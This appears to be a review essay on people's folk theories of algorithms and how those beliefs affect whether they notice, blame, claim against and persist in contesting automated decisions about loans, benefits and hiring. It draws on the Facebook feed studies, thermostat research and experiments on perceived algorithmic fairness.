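# Folk theories of AI and people's ability to contest automated decisions

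## Folk theories, automated decisions and the steps of contesting one

Government agencies, lenders and employers use software to decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines, using either fixed rules or a model trained on earlier cases. The person it concerns is the decision subject. Decision subjects rarely see how the software works. Instead, they form folk theories, which are informal explanations, based on experience and hearsay, of how the system works and why it does what it does. Researchers in law, psychology and human-computer interaction have studied such beliefs for decades, and it is reasonable to ask whether they affect who gets a wrong decision corrected.

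Suppose Ruth, who earns £2,300 a month, applies to her bank for a car loan. Somebody typing in her payslip drops a zero, the bank's software compares £230 with the monthly repayments, and Ruth gets a message that her application was unsuccessful. A bank employee could correct this in a minute, but first Ruth has to suspect that the refusal is a mistake. She also has to attribute the mistake to the bank, find out that she may ask for a review, and keep asking if nobody replies. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, found a similar list in proposals from Australian organisations: a person needs to know that a decision has been made, that there is a way to challenge it, and enough about it to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile.

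### False and useful, true and useless

The term "folk theory" was in use well before people worried about algorithms. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, applied it to thermostats. He called such a theory "folk" because a social group shares it and people acquire it from everyday life, and a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to similar situations, allow predictions and guide behavior. A later definition by French and Hancock, quoted in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020), omits the group and refers to one person's intuitive, causal explanation of a system.

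A mental model is the picture of a system that a person uses to predict it, and a folk theory is the part of that picture they can put into words. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) instead describes folk theories as the incomplete beliefs people fall back on when they lack a structured model, and also as a broader category than mental models, since they can include ideas about what the system's builders are after. A mental model need not match the machinery, just as people can work a fridge's controls without understanding the refrigeration cycle. Popowski and colleagues showed 1,250 people social media feeds, told them nothing about the ranking, and had them guess which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher. People did well even with algorithms built on large language models, provided that the algorithm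 followed one familiar concept and applied it much as they would themselves. When any of those conditions failed, their guesses were close to chance, even for algorithms that did little more than count words. The experiment tested only prediction, and no participant had a decision to dispute.

Algorithm awareness, which means knowing that an automated system is involved at all, is more basic than either. It is low in areas where a refusal can do harm. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits and 24% had heard of AI that estimates whether someone will repay a loan. The figure for driverless cars was 93%, though they were not yet part of everyday life in Britain. People who have heard of AI that assesses benefits or loans may still not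 know that it has just turned them down. A person can also have a theory about her refusal without any algorithm awareness, such as that the manager disliked her.

Kempton's study of home thermostats shows how a false theory can be useful. A thermostat is a switch that turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Many people treat it as a valve, like a gas pedal, and think a higher setting pushes out more heat. Of the 12 people Kempton interviewed in Michigan, two held the valve theory in full and at least three in part. Drawing also on two other small studies, he estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans used at least some of it. The theory is false, but it leads people to expect, correctly, that a lower setting burns less fuel. One woman's husband held the correct theory and used it to argue that turning the heat down at night saved nothing,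 because the furnace would have to warm everything up again in the morning. He was wrong because he had no theory of how a warm house loses heat.

The same can happen at the bank. Suppose Ruth believes that the computer has a grudge against cleaners. The belief is false, but it makes her angry enough to go to the branch and demand to see her file, where she finds the mistyped £230. Her neighbour, whose file has the same error, correctly believes that the bank uses a statistical model of past borrowers. He concludes that he can't argue with statistics and goes home without asking to see his file.

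There is some evidence, from research on social media, that people do react as the neighbour did. *When knowing more means doing less* is a survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those who knew more about feed algorithms worried more about misinformation and filter bubbles, but had weaker intentions to correct or report false posts. The suggested explanation is a kind of cynicism, the feeling that nothing one does will change the system. However, the survey did not measure cynicism, and its findings are correlations between knowledge and stated intentions, so they support the idea only weakly.

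Kempton's clearest valve theorist, a man called Bill, had a complete account of how his thermostat worked but still called himself ignorant about it. People at Kempton's talks also seemed to hold back questions for fear of having the "wrong" theory. Someone who feels this way about a thermostat may well feel it more strongly when questioning a bank's decision. Bill also worked out part of the correct theory during the interview, but seven months later he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits. This is only one case, but it is a reason to doubt that a paragraph of explanation in a refusal letter will replace what the reader already believes.

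### Noticing, blaming, claiming, and persisting

The usual terms for the steps from a harm to a dispute come from *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), which describes three. The first is "naming", here called noticing, in which a person comes to see an experience as an injury. For example, shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation for ten years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing, until they came to see their condition as a disease. The second is blaming, in which the person holds somebody else at fault and believes that something might be done about it, however unlikely. This distinguishes a grievance from a complaint against no one in particular. The third is claiming, in which the person takes the grievance to whoever they think is responsible and asks for a remedy. A dispute begins if the other party rejects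 the claim or delays in a way that the person takes for resistance.

Felstiner and colleagues held that most people drop out early, before anyone in authority hears from them. They based this on a couple of studies from the 1970s, since their own paper offers a framework and no new data. If they were right, the number of appeals against an automated system is a poor guide to how many mistakes it makes. They also suspected that cheaper courts and free lawyers mostly help people who have already reached the dispute stage, so reforms meant to reduce inequality could increase it.

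For automated decisions it makes sense to add a fourth step, persisting until the decision changes, because Ruth gains nothing from a complaint that sits in a queue. Sarat (1984), in *Emergence of Disputes*, also counted four stages. In a survey by Myers West that Lyons and colleagues describe, 230 of 519 social media users had appealed against a platform's moderation. Many had found no instructions for appealing, and some complained that they never got an answer.

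The steps don't have to come in order, either. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a synthesis of 572 articles that use or cite the sequence, presents it as one in which people move back and forth. Ruth might complain first, out of irritation, and learn only from the bank's reply that there was anything to notice. The synthesis calls the original framework linear, which seems a little unfair because Felstiner and colleagues themselves described the stages as unstable and incomplete.

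A belief could stop Ruth at any of these points. She may not notice the error because she assumes that computers get figures right. Lyons and colleagues point out that people often regard technology as more objective and accurate than humans, and so may never consider that the decision could be wrong. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), 777 people in the United States rated human and automated decisions in one of four imagined settings: health insurance, hiring, prison sentencing and mortgages. Participants clearly preferred the human in three of the four, however, and what they liked about automation was its efficiency and its apparent objectivity in structured tasks. Handling an income figure on a form, where Ruth's error occurred, is a very structured task, so she may be inclined to trust the computer there.

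If she does notice, she may blame herself. Felstiner and colleagues drew on attribution theory, the psychology of how people assign causes, to argue that self-blame makes a person less likely to recognize an injury, or to speak up about it if she does. Thinking "I've always been bad with money" would be enough to have this effect. She might also see the computer's decision as unpleasant but nobody's fault.

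At the claiming step, Ruth may think that no human can overrule the system, or that a refused loan isn't something people formally complain about. Balmer, Denvir and colleagues (2026), in *What makes a legal problem?*, tested something close to this in experiments that varied the features of civil disputes. The features affected whether people saw a problem as legal, and those who did were more inclined to seek legal help. Finally, if Ruth does complain and hears nothing for six weeks, whether she writes again depends partly on whether she thinks the silence means a backlog or a refusal.

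On a rival view, folk theories matter little, because people are kept from appealing by the money and time it takes and by fear of the institution they would have to challenge. Ruth could understand credit scoring perfectly and still not appeal, because she works nights and needs the same bank to extend her overdraft. Felstiner and colleagues themselves described Americans as fearful of disputing, and relief from trouble as uncertain and costly. Lyons and colleagues also list cost and time among the barriers to taking an automated decision to court, along with not knowing one's legal rights, which is again a matter of belief.

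If the money, time and effort of appealing are what hold people back, making appeals free and quick should bring in many more, even if people's beliefs stay the same. If beliefs matter more, people who face the same form and the same wait should behave differently depending on what they think went wrong, and news that the system makes mistakes should lead to more appeals even if the form is no shorter. The two explanations will usually be hard to separate in real cases, because fear is partly a belief about what the other side will do, and people respond to the difficulty they expect, which may be far from what they would actually face.

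### Three kinds of error

How much a folk theory helps also depends on what has gone wrong. Ruth's case involves a data error, meaning that the decision relied on false information about her. The lender's rule may be sensible, and a payslip is enough to correct the error.

A rule error is different, because the decision can be wrong even when all the facts are right. For four years the Australian government ran a system, now known as Robodebt, that matched welfare payments against tax returns and automatically raised debts against recipients. The letters pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove that a debt existed. A payslip might help one person disprove a debt, but the fault was in the rule and applied to everyone who received a letter.

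A prediction error is a wrong forecast from correct facts. Imagine that hiring software reads an applicant's accurate CV, applies lawful criteria and scores her as a probable bad fit, when in fact she would have done the job well. This is the hardest kind to show, since she never gets the job and so nobody ever sees the forecast fail. (The equivalent in lending is a safe borrower with a high default score, an example in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), which gives formal definitions of when such a decision is open to challenge.)

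Ruth's theory about the grudge against cleaners worked because it happened to lead her to her file. It could just as easily have led her to a lawyer to argue discrimination, which is a claim about the rule, and the missing zero might never have been corrected.

### What it means to contest a decision

Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong and should change, which is also how *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses the term. Seeking recourse means treating the decision as correct and changing one's circumstances, for example by earning more or paying off a card, to get a better answer next time. Ruth already earns enough, so advice on how to raise her income is no use to her.

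Beyond that, there is less agreement than one might expect. In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on a set of ethical principles for AI, one of which was that people must be able to challenge an algorithm's use or output. Lyons and colleagues read the 116 published submissions and analysed the 65 that touched on contesting, appeals or remedies. Some submitters treated the ability to contest as a principle in its own right, and others as a means to fairness or accountability. They shared the idea that it protects individuals against a more powerful decision maker. Most also assumed that the procedures for contesting human decisions would work for automated ones. A person would review the decision, first within the organisation and then perhaps at an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court. Few asked whether those procedures suit a system that makes thousands of decisions at once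 and that its own operators may not be able to explain.

Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, so they show what organisations think a decision subject needs. Lyons and colleagues doubt that contesting protects people well, because the whole burden falls on the person with the least time and information. An appeal, a formal request for the organisation or an outside body to review the decision, helps only those who make one. In the Robodebt case, a tribunal overturned individual debts, but the system kept running and many people never challenged their notices. The government conceded only after a class action that the scheme was unlawful. Lyons and colleagues conclude that contestability should be the last line of defence. Some laws, including the European Union's data protection regulation, give people a right to contest decisions, but the right alone does not ensure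 that people will use it.

### Four things a study can measure

Research on whether people contest automated decisions can record four outcomes. An attitude is what a person thinks or feels, for instance that a decision is unfair. An intention is what they say they would do, an appeal is something they have done, and a reversal is a change in the decision. Researchers have mostly measured attitudes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public opinion research, describes the work on automated decisions as centred on perception, trust and fairness. It also cites a check of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that the papers often defined trust incompletely or not at all.

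Feeling comfortable with AI, intending to seek help, appealing and winning an appeal are separate outcomes, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of the next. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 65% of people said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI. This is an attitude, and we can't infer from it that 65% would appeal, or even read the letter explaining how. An appeal procedure could comfort many people without ever changing a decision. The experiments by Balmer and colleagues measured intentions to seek help with an imagined problem, which take none of the effort of actually seeking help. The 230 users in Myers West's survey reported that they had appealed, but we can't tell from this how many won.

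Reversals are the outcome that matters to Ruth, but they are also hard to interpret. If an agency overturns half of the decisions that people appeal, half of all its decisions may be wrong, or nearly all of them may be right and only the people with the strongest cases appealed. Telling these apart would require information about the people who never appealed.

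## What people believe about algorithms: the social media feed studies

Much of the early research on folk theories of algorithms concerned one product, Facebook's News Feed. About 864 million people a day were looking at it by September 2014. Facebook's software selects which of the posts by a user's friends appear in the feed, and doesn't indicate what it has left out. The feed suited researchers studying how people explain a system they can't see, because the researchers could retrieve the missing posts and show them to people.

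In *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) asked 40 Facebook users from around Champaign, Illinois, whether a public post by an imaginary friend, Sarah, would appear in their feed. The researchers chose participants to resemble the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and social class. Twenty-five of them (62.5%) didn't know that Facebook filtered anything and were sure the post would appear. If they missed a post, they thought it was because they had scrolled too fast or hadn't visited often enough.

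The researchers then opened FeedVis, a tool they had built to list everything a person's friends had posted beside the posts that had reached the feed. Eleven of the 25 discovered they had been wrong about their friends. Seven had assumed certain friends never posted. One thought a friend with family troubles had closed her account, and others had taken a friend's silence to mean they weren't close. Eslami and colleagues also cite earlier research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, when the pictures appeared so often because other users liked them.

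These people had noticed that something was missing, but some blamed themselves or a friend and so had no reason to complain to Facebook.

The other 15 participants knew about the filter. Most had noticed that some friends turned up far more often than others, and several reasoned that there was too much on Facebook to show it all. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference, but those who knew visited Facebook about 27 times a day on average, against 7 for the rest. All seven people who ran a page or group knew, probably because Facebook shows page managers how many people each post reaches. The six who had never changed a feed setting did not know. With 40 people and no experiment, though, we can't tell whether tinkering taught people about the filter or whether already suspecting a filter led them to tinker.

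Many participants were angry at first when FeedVis showed them what Facebook had hidden from their feeds. By the end of the session, 21 of the 40 appreciated the filter, often after seeing how much of the hidden material was other people's birthday messages. Two to six months later, 30 participants answered questions by email, and 83% said they had changed how they used Facebook. Satisfaction was the same or higher for 24 and lower for six. One person felt less snubbed when a post got no response, and another had quit Facebook because she felt lied to.

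These results cover attitudes and self-reported habits, and there was no control group. The habits are also closer to recourse than to contesting, because people changed their own behavior to get a better feed and left the filter as it was. They switched to the chronological feed, chose their "likes" more carefully, or visited a friend's page so that the friend would show up again.

### Ten theories, or five

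Eslami and colleagues described the participants' theories in a second paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016). They counted ten, and the news site Quartz listed them all in *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”*. Some people thought that Facebook shows you more of the friends you interact with, of people who resemble you, or of whoever befriended you recently. Others thought that it favors popular posts, original photos over shared ones, or plain text over text with a picture. Still others thought that friends who post constantly drown out the rest, that hiding things through the settings shapes the feed, or that Facebook chooses posts at random. The "Eye of Providence" theory was that Facebook sees everything and no user can hope to understand it.

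When the researchers asked participants how they would take control of their feeds, the participants used only two of the ten theories, those about interacting with friends and about settings. Eight people could think of nothing to do. Someone who believes that posts appear at random has an explanation that gives her nothing to try. Ruth's neighbour was in much the same position when he decided he couldn't argue with statistics.

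People can also feel in control without having control. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) mentions an experiment in which people were more satisfied with their news feed after getting placebo controls, which did nothing.

Rader and Gray (2015) surveyed Facebook users instead of running a laboratory study. They asked users whether they believed that their feed showed every post their friends made, and analysed the written explanations, which contained a wide range of beliefs about causes. But the question itself suggests that Facebook might hide posts, which some respondents may never have considered, and it suggests this more strongly than the imaginary post by Sarah did.

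To find out how common such theories are, a German team interviewed 30 internet users in person and identified five theories in their answers. The economic orientation theory is that algorithms serve companies' commercial interests. The personal interaction theory is that they respond to what the user does, the popularity theory is that they favor what many people like, and the categorization theory is that they sort things into groups. People who hold the fifth, the algorithmic thinking theory, credit algorithms with abilities they don't have. The team turned the interviewees' explanations into 19 statements and asked 331 people about them, using quotas to match the German population by age, gender and education.

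The survey suggested that the first four theories were widespread among internet users in general, but the fifth was not. The researchers thought this was probably because the fifth rests on false assumptions.

That explanation is hard to accept, because Kempton's valve theory of the thermostat was also false, yet common. The fifth theory may just have looked silly in a questionnaire. Ticking a statement is also easier than thinking of it, so the survey shows which theories people find plausible, but they might not think of the same ones when something goes wrong.

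For *Folk theories of algorithms* (2020), Ytre-Arne and Moe analysed open-ended answers from a representative 2019 survey in Norway. They also identified five theories: algorithms are confining, practical, reductive, intangible and exploitative. Only the last is much like anything on the German list. The Norwegian researchers wanted to know what people saw as the good and bad consequences of algorithms, so their theories are mostly about effects, while the German ones are about mechanisms. Other researchers later looked for the Norwegian theories among 20 Instagram users, found all five and added three more. The number of folk theories researchers find seems to depend a good deal on what they ask and how they sort the answers.

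### Where theories come from

In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues studied people trying to manage the impression they made on an audience the feed hid from them. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) studied LGBTQ+ users, who had particular reason to care about how they came across. These users had to keep re-evaluating their theories because platforms keep changing.

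Popowski and colleagues review this research and note that people build theories from their own experience and from outside sources, including other users. Some theories are little more than an awareness that an algorithm exists, while others describe a whole mechanism. People also keep theories that conflict with what the algorithm does, and sometimes hold several that contradict each other. In Popowski and colleagues' own experiment, participants gravitated towards familiar, unified concepts that they could apply themselves. If people do the same when they are refused a loan, they may prefer "they don't lend to cleaners" to a correct account that involves twelve weighted factors.

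### What each method can miss

Interviews let people explain their views in their own words, but they also push people to produce a theory whether or not they had one. One of the ten Facebook theories is an example. A participant suggested that a friend was in the "mostly shown" column because the friendship was new. That column existed only in FeedVis, so the participant was explaining something they had first seen a few minutes earlier. The researchers reported that people developed theories quickly once they had seen the filtering. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what Facebook users believed beforehand, but it matters less for refusals, since Ruth will probably also make up her theory on the spot when she reads the bank's message.

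Researchers can also ask people to draw a system. A drawing can show where someone thinks their data goes, but a company's motives are hard to draw. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's feed and Twitter from 3,375 people. With a second sample of 1,547, they grouped the metaphors into theories using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that go together. They then repeated the analysis with 1,597 more people. Metaphors are easy to collect in large numbers but can be vague. Someone who calls a feed a river might mean that it never stops or that nobody controls it.

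Researchers can compare people's beliefs with the facts by showing them the hidden filtering, as FeedVis did, but this also changes the beliefs. It also requires access to what the system hid, which a bank or a benefits agency may not give. Popowski and colleagues, who tested people's predictions, point out that research on folk theories usually records what people believe without checking whether it is correct.

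People may also be wrong about their own reasons. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), participants chose posts from r/popular, a feed on the discussion site Reddit. They rarely mentioned a post's rank as an influence, yet rank strongly affected what they chose. People who say they didn't appeal a decision because it would have been pointless may likewise be mistaken about what stopped them.

### Chatbots, and AI that people haven't heard of

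People know that a chatbot is a machine, so their beliefs about it are more about what sort of thing it is than about whether an algorithm is present. The Ada Lovelace Institute survey of late 2024 found that 61% of UK residents had heard of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 40% had used them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites surveys in which people compared AI to tools or genies and thought it conscious to varying degrees. As the title indicates, describing the models as companions changed which mental capacities people thought they had. A folk theory can thus come partly from how a supplier describes its product.

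People who know about chatbots don't necessarily recognize what chatbots write. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), Americans guessed on average that 42.4% of the US population used chatbots to write messages, which the researchers considered an underestimate. They thought their friends, relatives and colleagues were much less likely to do so.

People's knowledge of automated decisions has a similar gap. According to *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a UK government survey, nearly everyone online has heard of AI. But in the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey, awareness of AI in welfare and lending was low and had not risen significantly since the institute's survey two years earlier. Concern about the welfare systems had risen from 44% to 59%, although differences between the two samples make the comparison rough. Since so few people had heard of these systems, most of those who were concerned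 must have learned of them from the questionnaire. The researchers didn't ask whether people had ever been subject to such a system, because they thought most would find it hard to say. Hiring software was not among the eight uses of AI in the 2024 survey.

People can also have mistaken theories about what they could do if something went wrong. FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey that Britain's financial regulator commissioned in April 2026, asked 5,026 consumers what they could do if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot turned out badly. There is no formal route for complaint, and 40% knew this. Another 39% didn't know, and 21% believed in at least one protection that doesn't exist. Among people who used AI for their finances, 41% believed in at least one. Using AI evidently hadn't taught them much about their rights, though people who believe in protections may also be more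 willing to use it. The question was about bad advice, and people might do better or worse if asked about a refused loan.

### One decision instead of thousands of posts

Findings about feeds may not carry over to decisions about benefits, loans and jobs. *Making Sense of Algorithm* (2025) describes folk theories as based on recurrent experience, and feed users get plenty of it. They can like a post, see how the feed changes and try something else. Someone who has lost a benefit has only one letter to go on. She can't test the system by reporting a different income, because that would be fraud, and she can't look at other claimants' files as a Facebook user can look at friends' pages.

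Acting on a theory can also change a feed, since the software learns from what users do. A person who ignores a friend's posts because she thinks Facebook hides them may end up seeing fewer of them. By contrast, Ruth's opinion of the bank has no effect on the £230 in her file. But users don't always succeed in changing their feeds, even with all this practice. Some TikTok users have kept getting the kind of video they had repeatedly signalled they didn't want.

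A social media feed has no correct version, whereas a benefit decision can be wrong in law or in fact, and someone with authority can reverse it. When Eslami and colleagues let participants rearrange their feeds, the participants moved 43% of their friends to a different category on average, but this showed only that Facebook had misjudged their tastes.

A refusal is easier to notice than a hidden post because it usually arrives as a message. The person also has more reason to look into it when her rent depends on the answer. But she can't tell from the refusal alone whether it was a mistake, and with only one decision to go on, she will have to rely more on hearsay and her past dealings with the institution. Her theory may then be mostly about the bank or the benefits office rather than the software.

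## Whom people blame when a machine decides: the experiments

Ruth may not care whether a person or a program turned her down if she thinks of the refusal as the bank's doing. Psychologists can test whether it matters by describing the same decision to two groups, telling one that a person made it and the other that an algorithm did. Because the decision is the same, any difference in the groups' answers comes from their beliefs about people and algorithms. These experiments have mostly measured attitudes, such as how fair a decision seems, how angry it makes people and whom they hold responsible.

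### Work for a machine and work for a person

For *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) recruited 228 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks. Each read one of four workplace stories, in which either a manager or an algorithm made a decision, and rated the decision's fairness from 1 to 7. Two stories involved what Lee called mechanical skills: sending a factory worker to check a machine part, and calling a barista in for a shift as customer numbers rose. The other two involved human skills: choosing engineers to interview, and evaluating a call-centre worker from recorded calls.

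In the two mechanical stories, people considered the manager and the algorithm about equally fair. For hiring, the manager scored 5.78 and the algorithm 4.20, and for the call centre the gap was wider, at 6.11 against 3.39. Lee had predicted the reverse for the latter two tasks, reasoning that algorithms are free of favoritism.

Participants' comments help to explain the result. Some thought a good applicant might fail because his resume lacked the right key phrases, and others doubted that software could judge a tone of voice. They assumed that a manager had the skill and authority to decide, although the story didn't mention how good he was at his job. In this folk theory, software counts things and people understand them. It gives a rejected job applicant a reason to be suspicious, but it wouldn't help Ruth, who was refused because of a simple comparison of two figures.

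Lee's hiring story also stops before anyone is accepted or rejected. Alex applies, and the manager or the algorithm reviews his application along with thousands of others. Participants therefore had no bad decision to react to and were judging whether an algorithm should do this work at all. The barista's story did include something objectionable, because he got only a few hours' notice of his shift. The short notice mattered more than whether the manager or the algorithm was responsible, and both scored below 4.

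### The same loan forecasts from an analyst and a model

People might call algorithms unfair simply because they expect algorithms to make more mistakes than humans. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) tested this in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* by showing people the mistakes. Their 179 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, looked at ten loan applicants, each with a forecast of whether they would repay. The researchers told half of the participants that a credit analyst had made the forecasts, and the other half that a statistical model had. After each forecast, participants found out whether the applicant had repaid.

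The analyst and the model made identical forecasts, which wrongly predicted that four of the ten applicants would default. Those four applicants were two men and two women for some participants, and all women for others.

By the end, participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and harder to understand than the analyst. The fairness gap was fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much answers vary). There was no significant gap until the first mistake. Ratings of both then fell, but the model's fell significantly further only among participants who saw the forecasts biased against women. In the end, participants rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model, and two described the biased analyst as fair.

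However, these participants could see that a forecast was wrong because the applicant had received a loan and repaid it. A refused borrower like Ruth can't see such a mistake, because nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. She is in the same position as participants before they saw the first mistake, when they rated the model and the analyst about the same.

### Passing and failing

Participants in those two experiments had no personal stake in the decisions they judged. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) led participants to think they did. The researchers told 579 Mechanical Turk workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. The workers submitted their IDs and were told at random that they had passed or failed; the researchers disclosed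 the deception at the end. Each worker also saw the algorithm's supposed error rates, which were either about equal for all groups or very unequal, for example 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women.

Failing lowered the algorithm's fairness rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. Even workers who had expected to fail rated the algorithm as less fair if they did. Descriptions of how the site had built and used the algorithm made almost no difference on average. In one description, staff would consider each of the algorithm's decisions case by case, which one might have expected to reassure people.

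Since the results were random, workers who passed had no better grounds for calling the algorithm fair than those who failed. If people react to real decisions in the same way, applicants whom a bank is right to refuse will feel about as wronged as Ruth does. Feeling wronged might prompt someone to check her file, but it is poor evidence that the file contains a mistake.

Wang and colleagues had no condition in which a human decided, so they couldn't tell whether people resent failing more when an algorithm is responsible. Ten studies by Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, in *Thumbs Up or Down*, compared consumers' reactions to being accepted or rejected by a person or by an algorithm, for example when a company evaluates applications. Consumers were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a person, but the difference was smaller for rejections, contrary to what managers had predicted.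 According to *Thumbs Up of Down*, an earlier abstract of the same research, people find it easier to take credit for an acceptance when it comes from a human.

Co-author Stefano Puntoni told Knowledge at Wharton that rejected customers protect their self-esteem by blaming the decision maker, whether human or machine. That is encouraging for Ruth, who might otherwise have blamed the refusal on being bad with money. The Facebook users who blamed themselves or their friends for missing posts hadn't known that Facebook filtered them. But someone who blames the bank to feel better about herself may not suspect a mistake. These studies also looked at how people react to a decision, not whether they ask for it to be changed.

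### Less anger at a biased machine

Other experiments suggest that people judge algorithms less harshly. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies about companies whose hiring treated women unfairly or, in one study, became fairer to them. The participants included Americans recruited online, a roughly representative British sample and employees of Norwegian technology firms. For the first study, the researchers recruited 240 Americans. Participants read about either a human resources specialist or an algorithm that rated resumes from one to five stars and discriminated against women. The researchers based the story on a hiring tool that Amazon had developed and then scrapped.

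People saw the algorithm as less motivated by prejudice than the specialist. Across the studies, they were also less outraged when an algorithm discriminated, and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The company also got less credit when its algorithm reduced inequality. Bigman and colleagues argue that people think prejudice requires a mind and don't believe software has one. Outrage increased when the story said that the programmers were men at a company known for sexism, presumably because there were now people with a motive. Even Norwegian technology workers who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

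Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, describe a related belief that algorithms treat everyone equally because they apply their rules regardless of who is being judged. People are therefore less likely to see bias when an algorithm's decisions leave one group worse off than when a human makes the same decisions. This was also true of members of stigmatized groups. People were also less willing to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory when an algorithm produced them. Willingness to act is a measure of intention, and it is closer to contesting a decision than a fairness rating is.

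The belief that a computer treats everyone alike is partly true, because software generally applies the same rule to everybody. But Amazon's tool marked down resumes with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and applying that rule to every applicant made it no fairer to women. Someone who holds this belief may therefore wrongly conclude that the computer can't have discriminated against her. She would then not notice the discrimination, which is the first step in contesting it.

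### Unfair, but is anyone to blame?

So people call algorithms less fair than humans, yet get less angry when algorithms discriminate. These findings are compatible because the studies mostly asked different questions. Lee asked whether it was fair for an algorithm to do a certain job. Bigman and colleagues described a wrong that had already happened and asked how people felt about it and who was responsible. If a boss decided a promotion by tossing a coin, the better candidate could call this unfair without thinking that the coin had anything against her. The comparison is imperfect, though, because she would probably be furious with the boss, whereas participants judged the company less harshly as well as its algorithm.

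Even with fairness and blame kept apart, some of the findings on how people judge bias still conflict. Mok and colleagues found that people judged the model more harshly than the analyst for errors biased against women, whereas Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that people saw less bias in a disparity when an algorithm produced it than when a person did. The results possibly differ because participants in Mok and colleagues' loan experiment saw women repay loans after the model had rated them unlikely to repay. A disparity alone is easier to explain away, since the rule might be right and the groups might really differ.

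Findings on motive also directly contradict each other. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster covering four studies and 1,252 people, reports that participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman is an author of both papers. The eight earlier studies probably deserve more weight, since the researchers registered their plans in advance for all but one. Still, the poster is a reason not to treat weaker outrage at algorithms as settled.

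### What happens when people are told how it works

Better evidence that fairness and blame are separate comes from an experiment in which the same people judged both. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025), 716 Americans read about a company that scores job applicants with an algorithm. An investigation then finds that the algorithm gives Black applicants lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications. The researchers varied only what they told people about the algorithm, which was the same in every version of the story.

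A third of the participants got no explanation of the algorithm. Another third read that it had learned to score applicants from the company's past decisions. The rest read this and a warning that the algorithm would repeat any bias in those decisions. Separately, about half of the participants first read two paragraphs on racial discrimination in American hiring, past and present. Everyone then rated the algorithm's fairness and their trust in it on a scale from -3 to 3.

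People who read the explanations agreed more strongly that algorithms perpetuate human bias, by 0.6 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but average ratings of fairness and trust hardly changed. Those ratings were between about -1.3 and -1.4 overall, so they had limited room to fall. The story itself also said that the algorithm discriminated, so people may not have needed to know why to call it unfair.

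The explanations did change whom participants blamed, according to an analysis in the paper's appendix. Without an explanation, participants blamed the developers most (5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7), the company less (4.9) and the algorithm least (3.9). Either explanation raised blame of the company by about half a point and lowered blame of the developers by 0.55 to 0.7. This makes sense, because if the algorithm learned from the company's own decisions, the bias existed before the developers became involved.

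The shift could matter in practice, since a rejected applicant can write to the company but is unlikely to know who wrote its software. Of all the explanations people were given in these experiments, this one most clearly pointed them towards somebody who could put things right. But the shift was modest, it was found in a secondary analysis, and the participants had no complaints of their own to send.

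The warning about repeated bias also lowered white participants' trust and their ratings of how fair the outcomes were, relative to those of other participants. It raised agreement that the company shouldn't use the algorithm, by about half a point among people who hadn't read about discrimination in hiring. With so many comparisons, one or two of these effects could be due to chance.

The paragraphs about discrimination had no effect on average, because they moved two groups in opposite directions. White participants who read them rated the algorithm as less fair than white participants who didn't, while participants of other races rated it as fairer. Ratings of the fairness of outcomes fell from -1.32 to -1.59 among white participants and rose from -1.56 to -1.17 among the others. Reading the paragraphs also made participants who weren't white less inclined to say that the company should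 stop using the algorithm.

Both groups still considered the algorithm unfair, and the evidence that they diverged is stronger than the evidence that either group's ratings shifted. White participants' ratings shifted by a statistically significant amount on only one of the four measures, the fairness of the process. The other group rated the algorithm significantly fairer on all three fairness measures but did not trust it significantly more. That group combined 127 Black participants with 123 Asian participants and others, although the story mentioned discrimination only against Black applicants.

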